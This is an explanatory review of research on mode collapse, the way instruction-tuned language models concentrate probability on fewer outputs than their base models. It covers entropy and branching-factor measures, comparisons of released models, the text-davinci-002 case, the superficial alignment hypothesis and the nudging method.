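# Why instruction-tuned language models concentrate probability on fewer outputs than base models

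## Next-token probabilities, entropy and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict very large amounts of existing text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers, human preferences or automatically checked solutions to produce a tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Tuned models are also called aligned, instruct or chat models.

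Given the same request, a base model often spreads probability over many continuations, while its further-trained, or tuned, version puts nearly all of it on one or two. This probability concentration leads to mode collapse, in which repeated samples give nearly the same answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that tuned models typically had two to five times fewer effective choices per token than their base versions. The effect is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is less certain.

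### Producing text one token at a time

The text that a model conditions on is its prefix. At the start of an answer the prefix holds the user's request and whatever instructions surround it. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program draws one token and appends it to the prefix, and the step repeats until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

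P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on tokens that the model itself produced. An early choice can thus narrow everything that follows.

Two settings control how the next token is drawn. Temperature, t, divides the network's raw scores before the program turns them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 into roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed the second setting, top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. With p = 0.9 and t = 1, it keeps the three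 most likely of the four words in this example.

Holtzman and colleagues made the cut because unrestricted sampling from GPT-2 Large, an older base model, drifted into incoherence. Tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together accounted for a good deal of the probability. Searching for the most probable continuation instead produced repetitive loops. They also observed that the same model's next-token distribution could be flat across hundreds of reasonable options in one context and peaked on a single token in another. Base models can therefore make concentrated predictions, and the remaining question is why tuned models make them so much more often.

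Temperature and the cutoff p do not change the weights the network learned in training, but both affect what a researcher measures. Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with p = 0.9 and computed their statistics after applying the cutoff. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.95. Absolute figures are therefore not comparable between the two studies, though base and tuned models can still be compared within each.

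### From base model to tuned model

The first tuning stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write example answers, and the developers train the network on them with the same loss as in pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. The text now comes in a chat template, which frames the user's and the assistant's turns with role markers and special tokens. Tuning typically trains only the assistant's side of the conversation, as G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*.

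Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It uses the model at the start of the stage as a reference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers itself, a separate reward model fitted to human preferences scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. In *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, the reinforcement learning stage draws eight answers per prompt at temperature 1.0 and compares their rewards within the group. If all eight earn the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal.

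These methods differ in whose text they train on. On-policy text is sampled from the same model that is processing it, and all other text is off-policy. RLHF and RLVR use on-policy text. SFT and DPO usually use a fixed dataset prepared beforehand, much of it generated by other models.

Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents this sequence for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. SFT starts from the finished base model, DPO from the final SFT model, the first round of RLVR from the DPO model, and the second round from the model produced by the first. A DPO model therefore also reflects the effects of SFT, and comparing successive checkpoints measures what a stage adds to the particular model it started from.

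Even "base" and "SFT" can hide several steps. The report on the institute's next family, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides base training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer contexts. From that base the developers built three lines, which Karouzos and colleagues describe in detail:

- Think, which reasons at length before answering, went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, then DPO on some 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.
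- Instruct, which answers directly, followed the same sequence with data from more sources. Its SFT began from the Think SFT model, though, so the distance between Instruct-SFT and the base model covers two rounds of SFT.
- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Training stages differ in more than their objective. In the *WildTrace* runs on Olmo 3 7B, SFT made two passes over its data and DPO made one, and SFT's learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) was eighty times DPO's. If SFT concentrates a model's probabilities more than DPO does, the difference in objective is therefore only one possible reason.

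### Entropy, branching factor and surprise

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n tokens are equally likely.

Suppose that a base model gives four possible next words the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of 1.28 nats. A tuned model gives the same words 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, for an entropy of 0.17 nats. Yang and colleagues take the exponential of the average entropy per token and call it the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. In this example, the base model has 3.6 effective choices and the tuned model has 1.18.

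The gap for one word, though it looks modest, compounds as the text gets longer. With a branching factor of B at every step, N steps lead to Bᴺ effective sequences. If every step were like this one, ten tokens would leave about 360,000 effective sequences for the base model and about 5 for the tuned one. But real sentences mix near-certain tokens with a few that have many plausible options, and the branching factor averages over both.

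After a top-p cut at 0.9, the base model in the example keeps three words and 2.9 effective choices, while the tuned model keeps one word and has an entropy of zero. Yang and colleagues could therefore connect low branching factors with the familiar observation that changing temperature or top-p has little effect on tuned models, since these models have few likely words to cut.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. Entropy is the average surprise when tokens are drawn from the model's own distribution. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate entropy for long answers from the average surprise of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation than the full entropy sum. This equality fails for off-policy text, which the model did not generate. If the next word in somebody else's sentence is the third of the four above, its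 surprise is 1.6 nats for the base model, not far from the entropy of 1.28. For the tuned model it is 4.6 nats, against an entropy of 0.17. A concentrated model gives much lower probability to text that departs from its own most likely wording, which matters whenever a researcher gives one model another's text.

These measurements require access to the model's probabilities. Outsiders can rarely obtain the full distribution for closed commercial models, and the base versions are seldom available, so most of the direct evidence comes from open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

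### Tokens, wording and meaning

Low token entropy, uniform wording and uniform meaning can each occur without the others. A model could answer "name a food and describe it" by choosing evenly among eight foods with its first token and then producing a fixed text of 99 tokens. Its entropy would be log 8, or 2.08 nats, at the first position and zero afterwards, which gives an average of 0.02 nats per token and a branching factor of 1.02. By these measures the model is about as concentrated as it can be, though its answers cover eight subjects. Another model that always picked haggis but described it in different words each time would have a high branching factor while covering only one subject.

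Measures of variety work on finished answers. The researcher samples several answers to one prompt and compares them. For wording, Karouzos and colleagues count the distinct short word sequences in the set and divide by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce, a correction for length. For meaning, they convert each answer into an embedding, a vector that a separate network computes so that texts of similar content point in similar directions. The mean embedding distance of K answers is then

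D = 1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. D is near 0 when the answers all mean much the same and near 1 when they have little in common.

On a story-writing task, the final Think model scored 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but the mean embedding distance between its stories was only 0.20, compared with 0.54. Its stories were more alike in content even though their wording varied more, so a study that measured only word sequences would have found an increase in diversity.

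Mean distance has a weakness of its own, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) set out in *The Vendi Score*: it loses sensitivity as variety grows. Take sixteen answers that fall into equal groups, identical within a group and wholly dissimilar across groups. With two groups the mean distance is 0.53, with four 0.80, with eight 0.93 and with sixteen 1.00. The last doubling of variety barely registers. The Vendi score gives 2, 4, 8 and 16. To compute it, one fills an n × n matrix with the similarity of every pair of answers, divides by n, finds the eigenvalues λᵢ and takes

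VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Like the branching factor, this score is the exponential of an entropy and can be read as an effective number, but it counts distinct answers rather than next tokens. It depends entirely on the chosen measure of similarity. Karouzos and colleagues compute it from the same embeddings they use for the mean distance, and they state that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

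### Two models, two texts

In the usual comparison, each model generates its own answers, and next-token entropy is measured as it does so. But this entropy depends on both the weights and the prefix, and the comparison changes both. After a few tokens, each model is continuing from text it generated itself, so the prefixes differ. They may differ even before generation begins. Yang and colleagues, following common practice, wrapped the prompts in a chat template for the tuned models only.

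The table illustrates the problem with invented average entropies, in nats. "Base text" means the base model's prompt format and output, and "tuned text" means the tuned model's template and output.

| Hypothetical case | Base weights, base text | Base weights, tuned text | Tuned weights, base text | Tuned weights, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text matters | 1.28 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 0.17 |
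| Only the weights matter | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each depends on the other | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The usual comparison fills in only the first and last columns, which are the same in every row, so it cannot distinguish the cases. To fill in the middle columns, a researcher has to give a model text that it would not otherwise have received or produced. One method is a prefill, in which the researcher supplies the opening words of the answer. Another is to run both models over the same finished text.

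The bottom row shows how the prefix and the weights can both explain the entropy gap. The weights turn a prefix into probabilities, so tuning can change how strongly a model responds to an assistant marker or to its own earlier sentences. Changing the text can then have a large effect on the tuned model and a small one on the base model. G. and Lindsey found this kind of dependence when they gave the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B the same texts. In such a case, the share of the gap attributed to the text depends on whether the text or the weights are changed first. Starting from the base model, changing the text first lowers the entropy by 0.18 nats, and then changing the weights lowers it by another 0.93. If the weights are changed first, they account for 0.38 nats and the text for 0.73.

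Even if the result matched the top row, the tuned weights would still be part of the cause, because they produced the tuned text. The result would mean that the base model could already make the narrow predictions and that tuning mainly supplied the words that elicit them.

The tuning data and the training objective are two further possible causes of the narrowing, both acting through the weights. If 97 per cent of the example answers for some kind of prompt open with the same word, a model that fits them perfectly will give that word a probability of 0.97, and the narrowness comes from the data. An objective can narrow a model even when the data do not. Where two answers are equally correct, a reward for correctness alone is the same whether the model gives each half the time or always gives one, so the reward does not prevent the model from dropping the second answer. Karouzos and colleagues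 criticise earlier work for blaming particular training methods without separating the method from the data. Separating them requires training runs that hold one fixed and vary the other, which are far more expensive than measurements on released models.

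## What comparisons of released base and tuned models show

### The text-davinci-002 episode

In 2022, users of OpenAI's API noticed that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time to questions that allowed many. When asked whether bugs are real, it tended to reply that there was no single answer and that individuals must decide for themselves, often assigning more than 99 per cent probability to each successive token. The older base model, davinci, answered the same question in many ways. When testers rewrote a sentence in the middle of a text-davinci-002 answer and let the model continue, it often returned to the same ending, once word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense.

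Random numbers gave a cleaner test, since a user who asks for one wants the answers to vary. For an integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. Text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers, and over a range of similar prompts its most likely number had between about 10 and 70 per cent of the probability. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. In a prompt that imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its numbers more evenly than davinci did, but the same code inside a chat transcript worked much less well. The bug example was also weaker than it first looked. When the prompt was just the question, a later check found 38 per cent on "Yes", 36 per cent on the start of the evasive answer and 12 per cent on the start of "Bugs are real".

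The testers assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and they based their explanations on that. One was that a reward model scores each answer separately, so a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer is not penalized for repeating it. Some also compared the model to an agent steering towards a goal. But in late 2022, OpenAI's documentation described the method as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7, so apparently the training involved no reinforcement learning.

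For months, people had attributed the behaviour to RLHF, which OpenAI had not directly applied to the model. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, so a more obvious explanation is the choice of examples, since keeping only top-rated answers discards much of the variety. But RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning may have copied the narrowness it produced. Outsiders could not check this. They had probably also compared the model with the wrong base model, davinci, when it was more likely tuned from code-davinci-002. This mistake mattered less because the two base models produced similar random numbers.

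A reply in 2023 compared the base model code-davinci-002 with two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained only the latter with RLHF, and it did not show the preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence that RLHF causes more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning. However, two of the four prompts imitated programming sessions, a setting in which text-davinci-002 had already behaved well.

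They also argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF limits how much entropy can fall, because it usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model's probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. They admitted that the limit under RLHF might be too loose to matter. OpenAI's reinforcement learning began from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and a penalty tied to that model would preserve whatever narrowing had occurred by then.

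Critics of the reply pointed out that next-token entropy may not capture the sameness users notice. They recalled an OpenAI model that was overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment and steered every story to a wedding party. Users also found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, regardless of the random-number test results.

### Confidence and accuracy

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after tuning. A model is calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. The tuned GPT-4 was much less well calibrated than its base version, and an update to the 2023 reply cites this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy.

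However, a model can put nearly all its probability on one answer and still be well calibrated. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 tended to be right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison is between model generations, so it doesn't show how tuning affected either model.

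*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the training stage responsible. It compares three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It measures calibration over meanings, so differently worded answers count together if they mean the same thing. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that the next-token loss is a proper loss, meaning that a model minimises it on average by giving the true probabilities, and that the DPO loss is not. That fits the data, but with only one lineage, the particular preference pairs could also be the cause. A proper loss also doesn't prevent narrow outputs when the tuning examples are themselves narrow, as they may have been for text-davinci-002.

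### The branching factor in Llama models

Yang and colleagues made the most extensive measurements of next-token concentration. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama-2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion), and later added Qwen3-4B and OLMo 2. The tasks included answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, continuing stories, writing news from headlines, and writing on a topic while avoiding banned words. In another task, the prompt was a string of random tokens, so the models had nothing meaningful to continue.

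For each prompt they drew 50 outputs and estimated the branching factor as

B ≈ exp( (1/M) Σᵢ [ −(1/Nᵢ) log P(yᵢ | x) ] )

where M is the number of outputs, yᵢ is the i-th output and Nᵢ its length in tokens. The bracket is the average surprise per token, which stands in for the entropy. To see why it can, at each position subtract the entropy from the surprise of the token drawn. Given the preceding text, this difference has an average of zero, so the differences at separate positions are uncorrelated and the variance of their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The deviations become small within roughly 20 tokens. For short outputs the researchers instead sum the entropy over the whole vocabulary, and they recommend switching methods somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens.

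A long sample gives a good estimate of the entropy along its own path, but other paths may have higher entropy. When the researchers raised the number of samples from 4 to 64 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated entropy kept rising, because small sets of samples miss rare, high-entropy continuations. They therefore treat the absolute values as lower bounds and trust the ratios more. If base models do have larger output spaces, their values are probably underestimated more, and the true gap would be somewhat wider than the measured one.

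The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens tends to give a lower branching factor, so values are comparable only within a model family, where base and tuned models share a vocabulary. The average also doesn't show where in a sequence the choices occur. Two successive choices between two tokens give four equally likely sequences and a branching factor of 2, as does a choice among four tokens followed by a token that is certain.

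The main result in the first version of *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) was that effective choices fell from an average of about 12 for Llama-3-70B to 1.2 for its tuned version. The revised version reports a two-to-fivefold reduction and places the tenfold drop at the first positions of the answer. The ratio of base to tuned choices was highest on random strings, where it reached ten, and generally lowest for OLMo 2.

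In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually falls over the course of an answer, even when the prompt is a random string. Measurements every five tokens show occasional rises. Tuning lowers the starting value and makes the early decline steeper. The average over a whole answer therefore depends partly on the answer's length, which complicates comparisons between models that write answers of different lengths.

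The researchers tested whether output length explains the lower branching factor of reasoning models, which produce a long worked solution before the final answer. On MMLU, they cut the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and the ordinary Llama-3 Instruct models to the same lengths. The reasoning models had the lower branching factor at every length, so length alone cannot account for the difference. The test does not show whether the difference comes from training data or from reasoning at length, because the models differ in both.

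Yang and colleagues compared the effect of tuning on the branching factor with the effects of model size, model generation and prompt complexity, meaning the amount of information or number of constraints in the prompt. For each influence, they averaged the branching factor at each level, such as each model size, and then averaged the differences between levels. Tuning had the largest effect in every task, by a wide margin. Model size and prompt complexity came next for the exam questions and news, and model generation came next for stories and the banned-word task.

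A factor's score in this ranking depends partly on how many levels it has. A factor with two levels, such as tuned or not, scores its full range, whereas one with five evenly spaced levels scores only half of it. Averaging can also understate the effect of complexity, because extra banned words could widen the distribution while longer news prompts generally narrowed it. Tuning's lead is probably too large for these problems to overturn, but "tuning" here also includes the chat template.

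### Sensitivity to sampling settings

To check that sampling settings affect tuned models less than base models, Yang and colleagues had the models answer 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU after five worked examples. The table compares the usual settings with full sampling (temperature 1, no top-p cutoff) and gives the branching factor at the usual settings.

| Model | Accuracy at t = 0.6, p = 0.9 | Accuracy at t = 1, p = 1 | Relative fall | Branching factor at t = 0.6, p = 0.9 |
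|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% | 1.35 |

Within each pair, the tuned model's accuracy varies less, as expected. The revised paper describes the variation for tuned models as typically under 10 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy and was slightly more sensitive than the 70-billion-parameter base model. The first version's wording, around 10 per cent and up to 20, fits the figures better. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online note, makes the stronger claim that temperature is useless after tuning, which is nearly right for the larger Instruct model but not for the smaller one. Raising the smaller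 model's temperature from 0.6 to 1 with the cutoff in place reduced its accuracy from 63.0 to 57.5 per cent, and removing the cutoff reduced it further to 50.5. A branching factor computed after the cut at 0.9 excludes the tail of unlikely tokens, so it may look low even for a model that makes more errors when those tokens are allowed.

The last column is more surprising because the base and tuned models are almost equally narrow at these settings, at 1.31 and 1.28 for the larger pair. A lower temperature sharpens every distribution, and exam questions with worked examples already give a base model a good deal of information about what should come next. The two-to-fivefold gap is therefore specific to sampling at temperature 1 on a particular set of tasks.

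Models with similar branching factors could also differ in stability. The researchers resampled answers and computed the standard deviation of accuracy, which was 16.4 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 27.8 for its base. Within each size, the order of the deviations matched the order of the branching factors, so the researchers treat the branching factor as a strong predictor of stability. The relationship did not hold across sizes. The two DeepSeek distillations, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both had a branching factor of 1.23, but their deviations were 27.1 and 14.3 points. Presumably a small model has more questions on which one early token decides between a right and a wrong answer, which has little effect on an average over all tokens. The branching factor also had no consistent correlation with variety of wording.

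### Random numbers, games and poems

Complete answers can show whether tuned models lose variety on tasks that call for it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama-3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. One is Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three come from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe, and were taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the full sequence, which includes reinforcement learning.

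West and Potts first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers per model. The base models' answers were not perfectly uniform, but the tuned models deviated from uniformity roughly ten times as much or more. The tuned models favoured 7, as people often do, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. Seven was also the base models' most frequent answer, by a small margin, so tuning seems to have magnified an existing preference. By contrast, text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers in 2022 bore little relation to davinci's. Tuning can evidently sharpen a base model's preferences or replace them, and measuring entropy alone would not show which had happened. West and Potts also report that adjusting temperature to account for entropy did not remove the bias.

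The results were different when the models produced ten numbers in one answer. The first two columns of the table give χ², which is higher the further the overall frequencies are from uniform.

| Version of Llama-3.1 | Sequence χ², 8B | Sequence χ², 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
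| Tulu SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions came closer to uniform frequencies than the base model by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about 6.8 different numbers on average, so roughly three draws repeat an earlier one. The base models also most often produced three repeats, whereas every tuned model most often produced none. Numbers can therefore be evenly spread and still predictable, because picking a number rules it out for the rest of the sequence.

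The remaining columns show each model's net score, wins minus losses in percentage points, against a program that read the model's next-move probabilities and played the best immediate reply. A perfectly random player would score zero in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek, where the model picks a hiding place and the program searches one. The base models did best throughout. In rock paper scissors, their most probable move usually had a probability near 0.5, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct at times put almost all its probability on one move. Tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

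Human judges in a small poetry contest similarly found the base models' poems the most original, and tuning seemed to make the poems more pleasant but less original. West and Potts suggest a trade-off between these tasks and the skills that common benchmarks test, since models with better benchmark scores tended to do worse on the tasks. This inference is fairly weak, because most of the models share a base and were tuned with related recipes. The comparison does show that the recipe matters, since all the tuned versions at a given size began from the same base weights, and the SFT version usually stayed closest to the base.

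### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims more broadly that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and presents this as a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and their responses reportedly fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They plotted the responses, clustered them again and labelled what each one compared time to, but none of these methods supported the two clusters. They also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared the similarity of responses to one prompt with that of responses to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to a request about time will share a subject and probably a form, whoever writes them, so they will be more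 alike than answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported homogeneity to this, although some effect remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity, whereas the original paper concluded that the remedy must come from training.

Resemblance between tuned models from different developers does not measure how far each model has moved from its own base. Two base models trained on much the same web text might also agree, and two tuned models could each be very narrow around different answers. For newer models, the direct evidence on tuning comes from Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 stories.

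### Causes that change together

The gap between base and tuned models at the first token must come from the chat template, the changed weights, or both, because the model has not yet generated any text that could affect it. Later in the answer, the tuned model's own text can also affect the gap, and comparisons of the released pairs cannot separate out that effect.

The difference between Llama-Instruct and the Tulu models comes from their tuning, but the two recipes use different examples, preference data and sequences of objectives, so the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible. For text-davinci-002, outsiders didn't even know the training objective. Yang and colleagues began to separate the effect of the prefix from that of the weights by giving a base model opening words from a tuned one, and by replacing a model's own text with random tokens.

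## Changing the opening words given to a base model

Yang and Holtzman suggest that base models can already make narrow predictions before tuning. Given only a question, a base model could continue with several kinds of text, such as an answer, a second question or background on the topic. Once an answer has begun with "Sure", most of the alternatives become unlikely. On this account, tuning mainly teaches the model to produce such openings, and entropy is low afterward because the model makes predictions that the base model would also make after the same words. Researchers can test this without any training by giving a base model those words and checking whether its entropy falls.

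### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The suggestion extends an older idea about tuning in general. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and answers. The prompts were diverse, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The tuned model performed well, which later researchers took as indirect support for the hypothesis.

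*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of tuning is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis depends on undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Its supporters have also relied on different kinds of evidence: that tuning needs few examples, that it needs to change few parameters, or that a good prompt can replace it.

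The superficial alignment hypothesis could be true even if base models did not already contain the narrow predictions, because tuning could make a model more concentrated without changing its knowledge or formats. Lowering the temperature does this, since it reduces the entropy without adding knowledge or changing the ranking of possible next tokens. Tuning might have a similar effect by changing the weights.

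### How many tokens tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared tuned and base models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

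For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal and nearly 8 per cent were shifted, although the paper also gives a range of 5 to 7 per cent for shifted positions across three pairs of models. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words used in refusals and safety warnings. Factual content was mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for instance, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, and it could write the answer fluently after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

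Even a small share of shifted tokens can make a tuned answer very unlikely under the base model. The base model ranks at least three other tokens above each shifted token, so it cannot give a shifted token a probability above 0.25. If 7 per cent of a 200-token answer is shifted, the base model would have to produce 14 such tokens. Even if it gave every other token a probability of 1, the probability of the whole answer would be at most 0.25¹⁴, or about one in 270 million. A base model could therefore rank most of a tuned answer's tokens first and still almost never write that answer, which must be possible for the steering account to hold.

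However, ranks are a poor measure of concentration. If a base model gives its top-ranked word a probability of 0.4 and the tuned model gives the same word 0.97, the position still counts as unshifted. Tuning could therefore have sharpened the predictions at all of the 77.7 per cent of positions counted as unshifted.

Lin and colleagues also took a more informative measurement, the probability that the base model gave to the tuned model's tokens. On average, this probability rose over the course of the answer and could come close to 1 by the end, while the two models' distributions became more alike. So late in a tuned answer, the base model also often puts nearly all its probability on one token. This supports the idea that base models already contain low-entropy continuations. But the result probably overstates how concentrated their predictions are on ordinary tuned output, because text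 made up of a model's most probable tokens tends to be more predictable than sampled text.

### Nudging

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, used these observations to build a method in which a large base model writes most of an answer and a small tuned model supplies occasional words. It works as follows:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities from the prompt and the answer so far.
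2. If the most probable token reaches a set threshold, γ, the program adds it to the answer and returns to step 1.
3. If it does not, the tuned model continues the answer for up to 16 tokens. The program adds only the first word and returns to step 1.
4. If the tuned model's continuation reaches the end of the answer, the program keeps all of it and stops.

In one example, Llama-2-70B was asked how many of 43 children missed a basketball team if 26 got called back. On its own, the base model immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, Llama-2-13B-chat supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", after which the base model worked through the problem and reached 17. Whole words worked better than single tokens. When the tuned model supplied only the token "Sure", the base model would extend it to "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

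Llama-2-70B averaged 33.8 per cent on eleven benchmarks by itself and 57.9 per cent with nudges from Llama-2-7B-chat. The tuned 70-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 per cent. The thresholds were 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo. In most cases, about a tenth of the tokens came from the small model, and most of these were formatting or transition words.

Fei and colleagues chose uncertain positions because the predictions of base and tuned models differ most there. On a set of maths problems, Llama-2-70B and its chat version had different most probable tokens more than 90 per cent of the time when the base model's top probability was below 0.1. That probability was below 0.5 at only 11 per cent of all positions, but these included over 80 per cent of the positions where the top tokens differed. Some of this pattern would appear with almost any two models, because when several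 tokens have similar probabilities, small differences between the models can change which token ranks first.

Yang and Holtzman repeated the procedure with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying the nudges, and measured the branching factor. On the instructions that Lin and colleagues had collected, the branching factor fell faster with nudges than when the base model continued from its own text. It fell more slowly on MMLU exam questions, but still substantially. Most nudges came early in the answer. Yang and Holtzman conclude that tuning brings out low-entropy continuations that the base model already contains.

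They also read the early nudges as a sign that the tuned model's openings are improbable under the base model. This does not quite follow, because the rule triggers a nudge when the base model's top probability is low, regardless of which word the tuned model then supplies. If the base model's most likely word were "Sure", with a probability of 0.25, the usual thresholds would trigger a nudge even if the tuned model also supplied "Sure".

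The results also depend on the models used. Fei and colleagues had combined Llama-3-70B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the combination did worse than the small tuned model alone on many benchmarks. On the maths problems, the base model solved 39.7 per cent, the small tuned model 73.3 per cent and the combination 68.5 per cent. They attribute this to Llama-3's tuning, which aimed to improve maths, coding and reasoning as well as style. So for the models in the branching-factor experiment, tuning seems to have done considerably more than supply opening words.

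Nudging also failed to reproduce some of the tuned models' behaviours. In one benchmark, several people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say which side is up. Large tuned models tended to answer that there was a 50 per cent chance of tails. Nudged base models made this mistake much less often, and the nudged Llama-2-70B was right 57.4 per cent of the time, against 38.3 per cent for its chat version. Fei and colleagues always took the most probable token, so these results do not measure entropy, but they do suggest that tuned models can favour particular answers for reasons other than a few stylistic words.

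### The effect of the nudging rule

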